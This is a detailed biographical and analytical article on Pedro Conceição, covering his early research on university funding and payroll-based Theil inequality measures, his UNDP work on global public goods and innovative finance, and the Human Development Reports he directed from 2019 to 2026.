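# Pedro Conceição: career and work, from innovation policy to the Human Development Report

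## Education, career outline and early research on knowledge and inequality

Pedro Conceição is a Portuguese scholar of public policy who directs the Human Development Report Office (HDRO), the part of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) that writes the Human Development Report (HDR). He took up the post on 1 January 2019 and still held it on 1 December 2026, when UNDP quoted him as director in the press release *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns*. The director is also the report's lead author. MBRF, a knowledge foundation in Dubai, credits him with the reports of 2019, 2020, 2021/22, 2023/24 and 2025, the last of them on artificial intelligence. Before 2019 he spent 17 years in other UNDP posts. Before joining UNDP, he was an academic who studied the role of universities in a knowledge-based economy and how to measure inequality in places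 and years without household surveys.

### Education and posts

According to the World Bank's *Pedro Conceição* page, Conceição has degrees in physics from Instituto Superior Técnico, Lisbon's engineering school, and in economics from ISEG, the Lisbon School of Economics and Management. He then went to the University of Texas at Austin on a Fulbright scholarship and earned a doctorate in public policy at its Lyndon B. Johnson (LBJ) School of Public Affairs. He was also an assistant professor at Instituto Superior Técnico, where he taught and researched science, technology and innovation policy.

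His official biographies give no years for any of this, but the addresses on his papers help date it. His papers from 1998 and 2000 list an Austin address. Conceição (2001), in *Inequality Dynamics*, which he finished in April 2001, also lists a research centre at Instituto Superior Técnico. Six months later he was at UNDP.

| From | Post at UNDP |
|---|---|
| October 2001 | Deputy director, Office of Development Studies |
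| March 2007 | Director, Office of Development Studies |
| 1 December 2009 | Chief economist and head of the Strategic Advisory Unit, Regional Bureau for Africa |
| October 2014 | Director, strategic policy, Bureau for Policy and Programme Support |
| 1 January 2019 | Director, Human Development Report Office |

These dates come from two biographies that agree throughout, one for the Nobel Prize Summit and one from FEP, the economics faculty of the University of Porto. During his years in the Office of Development Studies, Conceição co-edited books on global public goods (2003) and public finance (2006).

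### The report, its index and its authorship

The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq launched the Human Development Report in 1990 with the help of Amartya Sen. They objected that governments judged development by national income alone. They saw the aim of development as expanding people's capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, with income as one means to that end. UNDP has published a report in most years since, each with a new theme and updated country statistics.

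The best known of those statistics is the Human Development Index (HDI), a score from 0 to 1 that combines a country's achievements in health, education and income. The office scores life expectancy, years of schooling and income per head, each between a fixed minimum and maximum, and takes the geometric mean of the three results. This mean is lower than the simple average when the results are uneven. A country with 0.9 for health, 0.9 for education and 0.6 for income has an HDI of 0.786, compared with a simple average of 0.80.

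That gap would put the country in a lower category. UNDP classifies human development as "very high" from 0.800 upwards, "high" from 0.700 and "medium" from 0.550. These cut-offs are conventions, and people's lives don't change when a country moves from 0.799 to 0.801, but they give forecasters fixed thresholds to use in their predictions. The world average is still below 0.800.

UNDP employs the office's staff and publishes the report but does not dictate its text. The UN General Assembly has recognised the HDR as an independent intellectual exercise, and the reports carry a notice that their findings do not represent the official position of UNDP or of the governments on its executive board. This independence does not extend to the office itself. The director remains a UNDP official, and UNDP's administrator presents the findings to the press alongside him.

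A report written under these rules does not necessarily express Conceição's own views. The citation for UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) lists the organisation as author and names no individual. Its web page points to an advisory board, a timeline of consultations and a list of acknowledgements that the office itself calls imperfect and partial. A lead author in that position chooses themes, steers drafts and answers for the result, but any given sentence may have started with someone else or survived as a compromise. An argument in an HDR is good evidence of what a team under his direction was prepared to defend. The papers he signed alone or with one or two colleagues, which include most of his early ones, are better evidence of what he thinks himself.

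### Ideas, skills and the university

Conceição wrote *On the role of the university in the knowledge economy* (1999) with Manuel Heitor, a professor at Instituto Superior Técnico who later became Portugal's minister for science and higher education. They start from theories in which the accumulation of knowledge is the main driver of economic growth. They reason that if knowledge drives growth, it should be possible to work out what a university contributes and which parts of that contribution someone other than the student or the customer should pay for.

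They divide knowledge into ideas and skills. Ideas are codified knowledge stored outside the brain, such as a chemical formula or a computer program. Skills are tacit knowledge that cannot be separated from a person, such as a surgeon's ability to operate. The two have very different economics. Any number of people can use an idea at once, and copying it costs almost nothing, whereas a surgeon can operate in only one place at a time, and teaching the skill to someone else takes several years.

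Ideas spread easily, so whoever pays for one collects only part of its value. Economists call a firm's own return on its research the private return, and the return that includes everyone else's gains the social return. Firms decide based on the private return. A firm that needs 20 per cent to justify a risky project will turn down one that would bring it 15 per cent, even if the project would be worth 35 per cent to society as a whole. Markets left alone therefore produce too few ideas, which is the usual argument for public funding of research.

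Skills seem to be the opposite case, because graduates keep the skill and earn the higher salary, which gives them good reason to pay for their own training. One could conclude that the state should fund research and leave teaching to fees and loans.

Conceição and Heitor dispute that conclusion, arguing that ideas depend on skills. Skilled people are needed to produce an idea, and a published formula is useless to a reader who lacks the training to apply it. Part of a skill's value therefore lies in ideas that benefit other people. A student weighing the cost of a degree against a future salary has no reason to count that part and so will buy too little training, for the same reason that the firm does too little research.

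This argument seems right about the direction but establishes much less about amounts. Even with a good estimate of how much value spills over from research, a government would not know how much spills over from a law degree compared with a doctorate in chemistry. The argument by itself is also not specific to universities, because company laboratories and technical colleges also train people who go on to have ideas.

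Conceição and Heitor observe that universities were facing greater demands from society while beginning to share their traditional functions with a wide range of other institutions. A university could try to meet every demand, but it would risk becoming more like a consultancy than a university. Conceição and Heitor want universities to become better at creating and spreading knowledge while keeping their institutional integrity. Their policy proposals therefore concern institutional arrangements that ensure diversity across the higher-education system, so that different institutions can meet different demands.

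### Measuring inequality from payrolls

Conceição's work on inequality began in Austin, where his co-author was James Galbraith, an economist at the LBJ School and the head of the University of Texas Inequality Project. Most research on inequality uses household surveys, which most countries have run only occasionally and which cannot be run for past years. In *Constructing Long and Dense Time-Series of Inequality Using the Theil Index*, the project's first working paper (1998, with a journal version in 2000), Conceição and Galbraith counted the data points in the best international collection of the time for the 26 years from 1970 to 1995. Only four countries had a figure for nearly every year. Brazil had 14, and France and Portugal had 4 each.

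For decades, many governments have published payroll statistics, often every month, showing how many people each industry employs and how much it pays them in total. These figures are enough to calculate average pay by industry, and from that the inequality between industries, but not the inequality within them. Using inequality between industries as a stand-in for total inequality requires a measure that splits exactly into between-industry and within-industry parts, as the Theil index does.

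The Dutch econometrician Henri Theil derived his inequality index in 1967 from information theory, which most people don't associate with fairness. *The Young Person's Guide to the Theil Index* (Conceição and Ferreira, 2000) explains it more intuitively, by comparing each group's share of income with its share of population. In 1970, the richer half of the paper's 108 countries had 36 per cent of the population and 82 per cent of the income. To calculate the index, Conceição and Ferreira take the logarithm of the ratio of income share to population share for each group, multiply it by the group's income share, and add the results. They get 0.46 for rich and poor countries in 1970. If each group's income share had equalled its population share, both logarithms, and therefore the index, would have been zero.

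For industries, the same calculation gives the between-group part of the index:

T′ = Σ p·R·ln R

Here p is an industry's share of all workers and R is its average wage divided by the overall average wage. Suppose half the workers are in an industry that pays 1.5 times the overall average and the other half are in one that pays 0.5 times that average. Then T′ = 0.5 × 1.5 × ln 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × ln 0.5, or 0.304 − 0.173, which is about 0.13.

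Total inequality, T, is T′ plus the Theil index inside each industry, weighted by that industry's share of total pay (p·R). If half of each industry's workforce earns 1.5 times the industry's average and half earns 0.5 times, pay inside both industries is as unequal as pay between them. The inside part is then also 0.13, and T is 0.26. If everyone within each industry were instead paid the same, T would fall by half and T′ would not change.

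Conceição and Galbraith acknowledge that T′ is no substitute for T. They claim instead that when T′ rises or falls, T has usually moved in a similar way. They tested this on Brazil using monthly data for 17 industries from 1976 to 1995, which gave them a continuous series, whereas the surveys had data for only some dates.

They also recomputed the Brazilian series with each industry's share of employment held at its 1976 level, so that only wages could change, to find out what was moving it. For most of the period the two versions move together, which suggests that wages were the cause. They diverge between 1982 and 1986, when the fixed-share series climbs steadily while the actual one rises sharply until 1984 and then falls until 1986. Conceição and Galbraith conclude that workers moving between industries drove the changes in measured inequality in those years, especially after 1984. However,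 they trust T′ to track T only so long as employment does not shift too much between industries, and that condition looks weakest in the same years.

The changes in T that T′ misses have two sources. Inequality inside an industry can change, or an industry that is very unequal inside can gain or lose weight in the total. Conceição and Galbraith reason that the effects of these weight changes should roughly cancel, because when some industries' pay grows faster than average, others' must grow more slowly. The effects do cancel if all industries are about equally unequal inside, but not fully if the more unequal industries are also the faster-growing ones.

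They compute a worst case for changes inside industries. The index for an industry is highest when one person takes the entire payroll, and it then equals the logarithm of the number of workers, which is about 13 for the half million in Brazilian food manufacturing. If every industry went from perfect equality to that extreme in one month, T would rise by about 12.5, and the reverse change would lower it by the same amount. The monthly changes they observed in T′ never exceeded 0.0044 in either direction.

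The worst case is therefore nearly three thousand times larger than the biggest movement in the data. It is worthless as a safeguard because it rules out nothing that could happen in a real economy. Conceição and Galbraith themselves call it highly exaggerated. They rest their case instead on the argument that firms are bureaucracies, which keep their internal pay scales fairly stable from one period to the next, with occasional exceptions such as Michael Milken's last years at the Wall Street firm Drexel Burnham Lambert. This is a claim about how employers behave, and the algebra does not support it. It is plausible from month to month in a steel mill, but less so over twenty years, when managers' pay can pull away from everyone else's within every industry at once.

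In another argument, they suppose that industry labels are meaningless and assigned to factories at random. Inequality within the groups would then have no reason to change differently from inequality between them. Real labels do mean something, so they can only shift variation from the unobserved inequality within groups to the observed inequality between them. The starting point is weaker than it looks, because with random labels and large groups, every group would have almost the same average wage. T′ would be close to zero, and its movements would be tiny compared with those of T.

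A better test is to examine the inequality within some of the industries. Conceição, Galbraith and Bradford did this in *The Theil Index in Sequences of Nested and Hierarchic Grouping Structures* (2000; journal version 2001), using monthly American data from 1947 to 1999. American statisticians sorted firms by codes of increasing length, so that a two-digit industry contains several three-digit industries, which contain four-digit ones. The Theil index at a finer level minus the index at the coarser level is exactly the inequality that the coarser data missed.

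In manufacturing, the inequality hidden within industry groups mattered a good deal for the level of inequality but little for its changes over time. Monthly changes in inequality measured with three-digit industry data accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in monthly changes measured with four-digit data. Changes in the two-digit data accounted for 85 per cent of the variation at three digits and 82 per cent at four digits, although the two-digit data distinguished only 18 to 20 industries and the four-digit data distinguished 226 by the end of the period.

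Some of this agreement comes from overlap between the classifications. In the late 1940s only 5 of the 38 four-digit groups differed from the three-digit groups above them, so the two series were nearly identical and their near-perfect fit means little. The results are more mixed where the finer codes added detail. The fit between three and four digits was still 83 per cent from 1988 to 1999, but the fit between two and four digits was only 36 per cent from 1982 to 1987. Conceição and colleagues also compared manufacturing with the whole American economy and found a fit of between 59 and 71 per cent. This comparison matters because the Brazilian series covered little besides manufacturing.

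The exercise gives the method real but limited support, because dividing industries one level further usually changes the picture of month-to-month movements only a little. None of these data show differences within a four-digit industry, such as that between a plant manager and a cleaner. One has to infer that going from industries to individuals would also change little, and it isn't obvious that this step is like the earlier ones.

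In a paper he wrote alone in April 2001, Conceição split the change in inequality over time into a part that depends only on the growth of total income and population and a part that depends on how income moves among groups and individuals. By assuming a rule for how income is distributed, he could then simulate a steadily growing economy. One such rule produced the pattern that the economist Simon Kuznets had proposed, in which inequality first rises with growth and later falls. Conceição describes the result as consistent with Kuznets's hypothesis. A simulation of this sort cannot show more than that, because its outcome depends on the assumed rule.

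The payroll method remained in use after Conceição left Austin. *Constructing Historical U.S. State and County Income Inequality Data from Industrial Statistics*, an August 2026 working paper by Choi and Galbraith, uses the same decomposition to build a yearly series for American counties from 1969 to 2022. It cites the 2001 article for the claim that inequality at different levels of aggregation moves in similar ways. Choi and Galbraith state that their index is a lower bound on inequality among workers.

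Choi and Galbraith also compared their index with outside evidence, which the Brazilian data had been too thin to allow. In levels, their national index correlates at 0.87 to 0.91 with the main published series from surveys and tax records. These high correlations are weak evidence, because American inequality rose over the period on all these measures, and any two rising series correlate well. In year-to-year changes, the correlations fall to between 0.05 and 0.22. Choi and Galbraith reply that the established series match one another no better. For example, annual changes in the income share of the top 1 per cent, taken from tax data, correlate at 0.05 with those in a Theil index taken from the census survey. This is a fair defence of the index against the alternatives, but it does little to support the original project, which aimed to follow inequality from one year to the next. The match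 is best where top incomes are mostly salaries and bonuses from work done in the same state. Annual changes in the index correlate with those in the top 1 per cent's share at 0.59 in New York and 0.71 in California, but at −0.05 in the median state.

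## UNDP work on global public goods, public finance and Africa, 2001–2018

Conceição joined UNDP in October 2001 as deputy to Inge Kaul, who ran the Office of Development Studies, a policy research unit in New York. Kaul's website dates her time there from 1995 to 2005 and lists her as the first director, from 1989 to 1994, of the HDRO, which Conceição now directs. She led the HDRO with Mahbub ul Haq when it was new, according to the office's tribute, *In Memory of Dr. Inge Kaul (1944-2023)*.

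By then Kaul's main subject was global public goods. Economists already used the term in journals, but Devpolicy Talks, a podcast on development policy, credits a 1999 UNDP book that Kaul edited with bringing it into policy debate. She edited two more books with Conceição on these goods and how to pay for them.

### Why countries supply too little

A public good, in the textbook sense, is non-excludable, meaning that nobody can feasibly shut others out of its benefits, and non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for everyone else. In *How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods*, Kaul, Conceição and colleagues (2003) give the example of the Pythagorean theorem, which people have used since antiquity without depleting it. A global public good is one whose benefits cross borders and are open to all, such as a stable climate.

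Suppose each of ten countries can cut its emissions for $10 billion, and each country's cut is worth $3 billion to every one of the ten. A country acting alone pays $10 billion and gets back $3 billion, so it does nothing. If all ten act, each pays $10 billion and gets back $30 billion. But any one of them would still gain by dropping out, because it would save $10 billion and lose only $3 billion. Within a country, a government can solve this problem by taxing everyone and paying for the good itself. There is no world government to do the same, so countries have to cooperate voluntarily. Conceição and Heitor had described a similar gap between private and social returns for firms doing research.

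### *Providing Global Public Goods* (2003)

In *Providing Global Public Goods*, Kaul, Conceição and colleagues (2003) set out to adapt the textbook concept of a public good to a world in which governments, firms and charities all help to supply such goods. Kaul and Ronald Mendoza, another of the book's four editors, wrote the chapter that redefines the concept. They distinguish goods that could be public because of their properties from goods that are public in fact. Whether a good is public in fact is partly a political choice. For example, a patent restricts a chemical formula that anyone could otherwise use, while free compulsory schooling gives everyone a service that schools could easily restrict.

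The new definition is more realistic but explains less. Non-excludability explains why countries wait for one another to pay. A good that is public only because governments chose to make it free may not have this problem, since they could charge for it.

Other chapters start from the public finance principle that people affected by a good should have a say in its provision, which Kaul and colleagues want to apply internationally. Their main example of its neglect is the International Monetary Fund, where 24 industrial countries held 10 or 11 executive board seats and 42 African countries held 2. Belgium's quota, which helps determine its votes, was 52 per cent larger than Brazil's, although Brazil's economy was more than four times as large at purchasing power parity. Kaul and colleagues propose an annual meeting of 29 heads of state, with most seats rotating among world regions.

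The argument about money affected UNDP most directly because UNDP is an aid agency. Kaul and Katell Le Goulven, the fourth editor, estimated that governments spent about $6 trillion on public goods at home and at most $32 billion on international cooperation to provide them. About $16 billion of that $32 billion came from aid budgets, or 30 per cent of all official aid. Kaul and colleagues object that aid is meant to help poor countries, whereas spending on disease control or a stable climate also benefits rich ones. They argue that paying for both from one budget takes money away from poor countries' own priorities. It also makes payment for a service look like charity, so a country that preserves its forests for everyone's benefit may get less than the service is worth.

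According to Carbone's *Supporting or Resisting Global Public Goods*, both rich and developing countries resisted the proposal. Rich countries questioned whether the money should be additional to aid. Developing countries feared that it would not be, and also objected to how the decisions would be made. The book warns about the same diversion of aid, but a separate budget line prevents it only if donors don't cut the aid line to fund the new one.

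The concept has outlasted these disputes. Club de Madrid's *Financing Global Public Goods at Scale* (2026) still begins its history of the field with Kaul and her colleagues, and the HDRO devoted a chapter, *Providing global public goods to manage interdependence*, to the idea in the 2023/24 report.

### Conceição's estimates of the cost of inaction

In his own chapter of the 2003 book, Conceição asks how to tell whether the world has too little of a public good. Under the standard test, which comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, supply is right when the cost of one more unit equals what everyone together would pay for it. The test is hard to apply because nobody can readily observe what billions of people would pay for slightly less climate change. Samuelson also had government spending in mind, whereas firms and households now pay for much of the supply.

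Conceição replaces the single test with a diagnosis of whether a good is undersupplied, underused, overused, badly designed or out of some people's reach. He first asks a technical question, such as how close the world is to controlling polio, and then expresses the shortfall in money or, in some cases, in its effects on people's lives. This produced the following estimates, in billions of US dollars.

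| Good | Cost of inaction | Cost of action | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial stability | 50 | 0.3 | 167 |
| Multilateral trade regime | 260 | 20 | 13 |
| Less disease | 1,138 | 93 | 12 |
| Climate stability | 780 | 125 | 6 |
| Peace and security | 358 | 71 | 5 |

Kaul and colleagues write that inaction on trade and disease costs about 100 times as much as action, but the accompanying figures give ratios of 13 and 12. Only financial stability has a ratio above 100, and its cost of action is incomplete because it covers only technical assistance from the International Monetary Fund.

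The ratios also compare costs that don't match. For climate, the cost of inaction ($780 billion) is the middle estimate of the loss in world output if carbon dioxide reached twice its pre-industrial level. The cost of action ($125 billion) is what industrial countries would pay each year to meet their targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Meeting those targets would not have prevented the doubling, so it would not have avoided the $780 billion loss. For disease, the cost of inaction covers only Africa while the cost of action covers developing countries in general, which makes the ratio too low rather than too high. The figures for peace are totals for nine conflicts in the 1990s, while most of the others are annual.

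These estimates don't show how much of the damage each extra dollar would prevent, which a government needs to know when deciding what to fund. Kaul and colleagues concede that the profiles are not yet a cost-benefit analysis. The estimates are still a reasonable argument for doing one, since even a ratio of 5 leaves a lot of room for error.

The companion chapter, *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today* (Kaul, Conceição and colleagues, 2003), adds that the costs of action end once a problem is solved, whereas the costs of inaction continue and grow. This is true of eradicating polio but doubtful for most of the table, because disease control and financial supervision need funding every year. In his notes to the disease figures, Conceição put the required spending at $93 billion in 2007 and $119 billion by 2015, with no estimate of how long it would have to continue.

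### *The New Public Finance* (2006)

In *The New Public Finance* (2006), Kaul and Conceição wanted to provide a theory of how countries finance cooperation and an inventory of the available mechanisms. At a discussion in Washington on 22 June 2006, Kaul said that the book had begun as a survey of public finance textbooks. Almost all of them assumed a closed economy, which surprised her, according to UNDP-USA's notes on the event (*The New Public Finance*, 2006). In a closed economy, a government taxes the same population it spends on, and it does not have to worry that firms will leave or that an epidemic will arrive from abroad.

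Kaul's chapter proposes replacing that picture with the "intermediary state". A government of this kind still asks what its citizens want, but it also tries to meet the expectations of investors, foreign companies, campaign groups and international organisations. *The new intermediary state*, a UNDP briefing note on the book, sorts these outside demands into two clusters, one for openness and competitiveness and the other for security and development. As evidence, it cites more than 150 indices that rank countries' performance and lists 135 of them, including credit ratings, the HDI and two versions of the Big Mac index.

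The list shows that outsiders have many opinions about how governments should behave, but it doesn't show whether governments follow them. The briefing note cites unpopular welfare reforms in Europe. However, a finance minister may cut pensions to please bond markets, because money is running out, or out of conviction, and the reform looks the same in each case.

Conceição wrote or co-wrote three chapters of UNDP's *The New Public Finance*. He wrote one alone, on the growing variety of financing mechanisms. He wrote another with Hari Rajan and Rajiv Shah, on new techniques for making money available at the right time, and a third with Mendoza, on how to work out when international cooperation is worthwhile and for whom.

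One tool he presented in Washington was the GDP-indexed bond, which ties a government's debt payments to the growth of its economy. Suppose a government owes $10 billion at 7 per cent interest and expects growth of 3 per cent. It would pay $700 million a year on an ordinary bond, regardless of growth. The interest rate on an indexed bond could rise and fall one for one with growth. If the economy shrank by 2 per cent, five points below expectations, the rate would fall to 2 per cent and the payment to $200 million. If it grew by 6 per cent, the rate would be 10 per cent and the payment $1 billion. The government would pay $500 million less than on an ordinary bond in the bad year, when its tax revenue is lowest, and so would have less need to hold large reserves.

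Investors would carry the risk instead and would presumably want a higher average return for it. They would also have to trust growth figures compiled by the borrower, which could pay less by understating growth. In *Expanding Resources and Enhancing Incentives for Investments in Science and Innovation*, a set of slides for a Lisbon workshop, Conceição (2007) acknowledged that such bonds existed only in an early form, such as warrants attached to Argentina's debt.

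Two tools for financing vaccines were further along. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation sells bonds backed by aid that governments have pledged over 20 years, so that the money is available at once. Its first bond, in November 2006, raised $1 billion at a yield of 5.019 per cent, only 0.31 percentage points above five-year US government debt. The benefits of spending early have to outweigh the interest, which comes to about $50 million a year. Conceição cites an estimate by Owen Barder and Ethan Yeh that providing funding early and predictably increases its impact by 25 per cent. If they are right, the borrowing is worthwhile, although it brings aid forward rather than adding to it.

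The other vaccine tool is the advance market commitment, in which donors promise to subsidise the price of a vaccine that doesn't exist yet. Companies have little reason to develop vaccines for people who cannot pay, so the promise creates a market. Donors pay nothing if no vaccine meets the specification. Five governments and the Gates Foundation financed a $1.5 billion pilot in February 2007 for vaccines against pneumonia and related childhood infections.

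### Objections to the 2006 book

UNDP presented the book at Davos in January 2006 with much larger claims. Thornton (2006), in *UN unveils plan to release untapped wealth of...$7 trillion*, reported the gains UNDP expected from six tools. Trading emission permits accounted for $3.64 trillion, and cheaper borrowing for poor countries, secured on the stable parts of their economies, accounted for $2.9 trillion. Together they made up about 90 per cent of the total. An enlarged version of an existing vaccine facility accounted for $47 billion. The gain from permit trading depended on the United States joining an international trading system, which UNDP admitted was a big condition.

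Andrew Simms of the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, told Thornton that the plan left open who would run these markets and who would benefit. He thought permit trading could bring poor countries enormous benefits, but only if governments first capped pollution and allocated the permits. Otherwise traders could be dealing in "stolen goods", because the atmosphere belongs to everyone. A poor country that joined late might find that others had already taken the permits. This is a strong objection to relying on the worldwide total of $3.64 trillion, which does not measure how much would reach the poor.

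Nancy Birdsall, the president of the Center for Global Development, who had written a chapter of the book, raised other problems at the Washington discussion. According to UNDP-USA's notes, she said that countries still failed to cooperate on many issues that mattered to developing countries, and that poor people suffered most when global public goods lacked funding. She also wanted aid to build countries' capacity rather than their dependence. Her most basic point was that many projects stall because no government wants to move first.

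This limits what financial tools can do. A vaccine bond makes it cheaper or quicker to carry out something governments have already agreed to pay for, but it gives a reluctant government little reason to agree. In the example of the ten countries, if the cost of a cut fell from $10 billion to $5 billion, each country would still be better off waiting, because its own share of the benefit is only $3 billion. The cost would have to fall below $3 billion before any country acted alone.

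Conceição's own presentation at the Lisbon workshop in November 2007 was more modest than the launch. He said the new instruments were less about providing more money than about providing it when it is needed, spreading risk sensibly and paying for results. He insisted that public finance "remains critical" and that innovative finance should not be used to bypass public budgets. Ten months before Lehman Brothers collapsed, he also warned that financial markets had become more opaque and more vulnerable to a sudden loss of liquidity.

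In the same slides, Conceição returns to his earlier subject, research and education. He suggests promising in advance to buy carbon-free energy technologies, as donors had done with vaccines. He also raises the possibility of student loans with repayments linked to later income, as in Australia. Like GDP-indexed bonds, these loans would require smaller payments in bad years. They would make paying for education less risky, but would not solve the problem he had identified with Heitor, that students ignore the benefit of their education to other people.

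### Africa and strategic policy

Conceição was chief economist of UNDP's Regional Bureau for Africa from December 2009 until 2014. During that time, UNDP issued the *Africa Human Development Report 2012*, on food security. His articles on development have appeared in journals including the *African Development Review* and *Food Policy*.

From October 2014, he worked on strategic policy at headquarters. According to his biography on the website of the United Nations System Staff College, which trains UN employees, he co-led the UN's participation in the G20 meetings of finance ministers and central bank governors, managed UNDP's part in the Financing for Development process, and contributed to UNDP's support for the 2030 Agenda, the plan that contains the Sustainable Development Goals. The biography describes his duties, but governments negotiate the agreements that come out of such meetings,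 and readers can't tell from the texts what any one official contributed.

Financing for Development addresses a problem also raised in the 2003 book, that governments decide related matters in separate places. UN DESA (2023), the UN's economic and social department, describes it as the forum where all member states can consider the combined effect of policies adopted elsewhere, for instance by aid donors or financial regulators. Its third conference took place in Addis Ababa in July 2015, while Conceição was in the post. The fourth ended with an agreement called the Compromiso de Sevilla, and Club de Madrid reports that the United States withdrew from it.

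## The Human Development Reports of 2019 to 2024 and of 2026

The first report under Conceição, published in December 2019, was about inequality. He had studied inequality in Austin using payroll data, but the 2019 team was more interested in inequalities that don't appear in such data.

### 2019: basic and enhanced capabilities

In *Beyond Income, Beyond Averages, Beyond Today*, the HDRO team distinguished basic capabilities, such as surviving early childhood and finishing primary school, from enhanced ones, such as a university education, good health in old age and fast internet access. The team's central claim was that poor countries were catching up in basic capabilities while the gaps in enhanced ones widened.

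From 2005 to 2015, life expectancy at birth rose by 5.9 years in countries with low human development and by 2.4 years in those with very high human development. Life expectancy at age 70, however, rose by only 0.5 years in the low group and by 0.8 years in the very high group. The share of adults with a higher education grew more than six times as fast in the very high group as in the low group, and broadband subscriptions grew 15 times as fast. The team gave the example of two children born in 2000, one in a very high HDI country and one in a low HDI country. By the age of 20, the first had a 55 per cent chance of being in higher education and a 1 per cent chance of having died. For the second, the chances were 3 per cent and 17 per cent.

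Whether the gaps were widening depends on how they are measured. In the low group, the share of adults with a higher education rose by 1.1 percentage points in ten years, to 3.2 per cent. In the very high group, it rose by 7.1 points, to 28.6 per cent. The ratio between the groups fell from about ten to about nine because the low group's share grew faster in proportion. But that share started so low that the difference still grew, from about 19 points to about 25.

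The report also introduced a gender social norms index, which uses survey answers to count biases against women in politics, education, work and control over their own bodies. Only about one woman in seven and one man in ten showed no such bias.

### 2020: adjusting the HDI for planetary pressures

The 2020 report, *The Next Frontier*, is about human development in the Anthropocene, the present age, in which people have become a main force shaping the planet. The team's central claim was that no country had yet reached very high human development without putting heavy pressure on the planet. This pressure harms some countries more than others. The team warned that by 2100 climate change could bring the poorest countries up to 100 more days of extreme weather a year, and that carrying out the Paris Agreement in full could halve that number.

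The team's new measure, the planetary pressures-adjusted HDI (PHDI), lowers a country's HDI according to its carbon emissions and its use of materials:

PHDI = HDI × ½ × [(1 − C/69.85) + (1 − M/152.58)]

C is the carbon dioxide emitted within the country, in tonnes per person. M is the country's material footprint, the tonnes of raw material per person that went into everything it consumed, wherever that material was extracted. The two large numbers are the highest values in the historical data.

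Norway had the world's highest HDI at the time, 0.957. It emitted 8.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, which gives 1 − 8.3/69.85, or 0.881. Its material footprint was 37.9 tonnes, which gives 0.752. Multiplying the HDI by the average of these two figures, about 0.816, gives a PHDI of 0.781. With this adjustment, Norway fell 15 places in the ranking, Luxembourg fell 131, and more than 50 countries dropped out of the very high human development group.

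The formula's main weakness is its scale. Because the worst value on record sets the zero point, ordinary levels of pollution lower a country's score only slightly. If the highest emissions on record had been 35 tonnes instead of 69.85, Norway's PHDI would have been about 0.725, with no change in Norway itself. The anthropologist Jason Hickel had already published a competing measure, the Sustainable Development Index, which avoids this problem. He divides a development score by an impact score, which rises steeply once a country exceeds its per-person share of what the planet can sustain. He also counts emissions where people consume the goods, whereas C in UNDP's formula leaves out emissions from making imports. Rich countries with heavy consumption rank near the bottom of his index.

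Hickel's index is a better test of whether a country lives within ecological limits, although someone has to decide what a fair share is. The PHDI requires no such decision and gives every country a reason to improve. If Norway halved its emissions, its PHDI would rise from 0.781 to about 0.810. But a high PHDI does not mean a country's way of life is sustainable, or that the rest of the world could copy it.

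Conceição said at the launch the next frontier was not a choice between people and trees. Six years later, the office returned to that idea with a very different index.

### 2021/22: falling scores and insecurity

The global HDI fell from 0.739 in 2019 to 0.735 in 2020 and 0.732 in 2021. It was the first time the index had fallen two years in a row since UNDP began calculating it 32 years earlier, according to Global Issues' *Human development falling behind in ninety per cent of countries* (2022). The decline returned the index to its 2016 level. Much of it came from a fall in life expectancy from 72.8 years to 71.4. The HDI fell in at least one of the two years in over 90 per cent of countries, and in both years in over 40 per cent.

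The pandemic explains most of this. *Uncertain Times, Unsettled Lives* addresses the broader question of why people felt insecure even where development had been going well. Six in seven people worldwide felt insecure even before the pandemic. The report attributes this to several sources of uncertainty that now reinforce one another: dangerous changes to the planet, deliberate economic transformations such as the move away from fossil fuels, and growing political polarization. Insecure people tend to trust others less and hold more extreme political views, which makes it harder for a society to agree on how to address the causes of their insecurity.

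The team used a study of 14 million books from the past 125 years to show that the unease had deep roots. In those books, phrases linked to anxious and distorted thinking had become much more common in recent decades. That evidence is weak because, as Benjamin Schmidt and two colleagues argued in a reply to the study, the mix of books had also changed, which could explain the apparent surge. The survey figures are better support, but they measure a feeling at one moment and cannot show that it was growing. The team recommended more investment (including in nature), insurance against shocks, and innovation.

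### 2023/24: polarization and gridlock

UNDP announced in June 2023 that the next report would explore how to improve collective action in an interconnected and often polarized world. The report, *Breaking the Gridlock*, appeared in March 2024, when the global HDI was heading for a record high. All the OECD's members, most of them rich countries, had regained or passed their 2019 level, but about half of the least developed countries had not. The gap between the top and bottom of the index had begun to widen after narrowing for two decades.

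The report's central claim was that polarization was preventing countries from managing problems they share. Nine in ten people said they supported democracy, yet more than half supported leaders who might undermine it. About half said they had little or no control over their lives. The team argued that people who feel powerless are more open to leaders who describe cooperation with foreigners as a loss, and that the resulting gridlock leaves the shared problems unsolved.

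The proposed remedy came from Conceição's earlier field, global public goods. The team sorted these goods by how individual contributions combine, because that affects which institutions can supply them. Every country's emissions count towards climate change, so climate stability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts and requires wide participation. Eradicating a disease depends on the country that does least, since the disease can spread again from there, so it makes sense to help the weakest country. A new vaccine needs only one successful laboratory, so it makes sense to reward the best team.

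The team also wanted a separate track of finance for such goods, alongside development aid and humanitarian aid. Conceição and Kaul had argued for something similar in 2003, and it's still a problem that donors could fund the new track by cutting the old ones. Polarization can't fully explain gridlock, because countries have reasons to wait for one another to act even when their citizens agree.

### 2026: a stalled index

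After the 2025 report on artificial intelligence, the office published *Thriving Together* on 1 December 2026. UNDP reported that the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 in a typical year before 2020. Only the pandemic years had been worse since the index began. At the current pace, the world would reach very high human development around 2060, not around 2030 as earlier projected.

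The projected date is very sensitive to the pace, so a few better years would bring it much closer. A distance that takes 35 years at 0.001 a year takes seven at 0.005. The evidence of a broad slowdown is firmer. UNDP found that every developing region was below its pre-2020 path. It also found that, for the first time since measurement began in 2010, there had been a rise in the number of people in multidimensional poverty, which means lacking several basic things at once, such as schooling and clean water. Expected years of schooling fell in about a third of countries between 2022 and 2025, according to *الازدهار معًا*, النبأ's Arabic summary of the report. The least developed countries' projected shortfall in HDI is nearly 2.5 times that of OECD countries.

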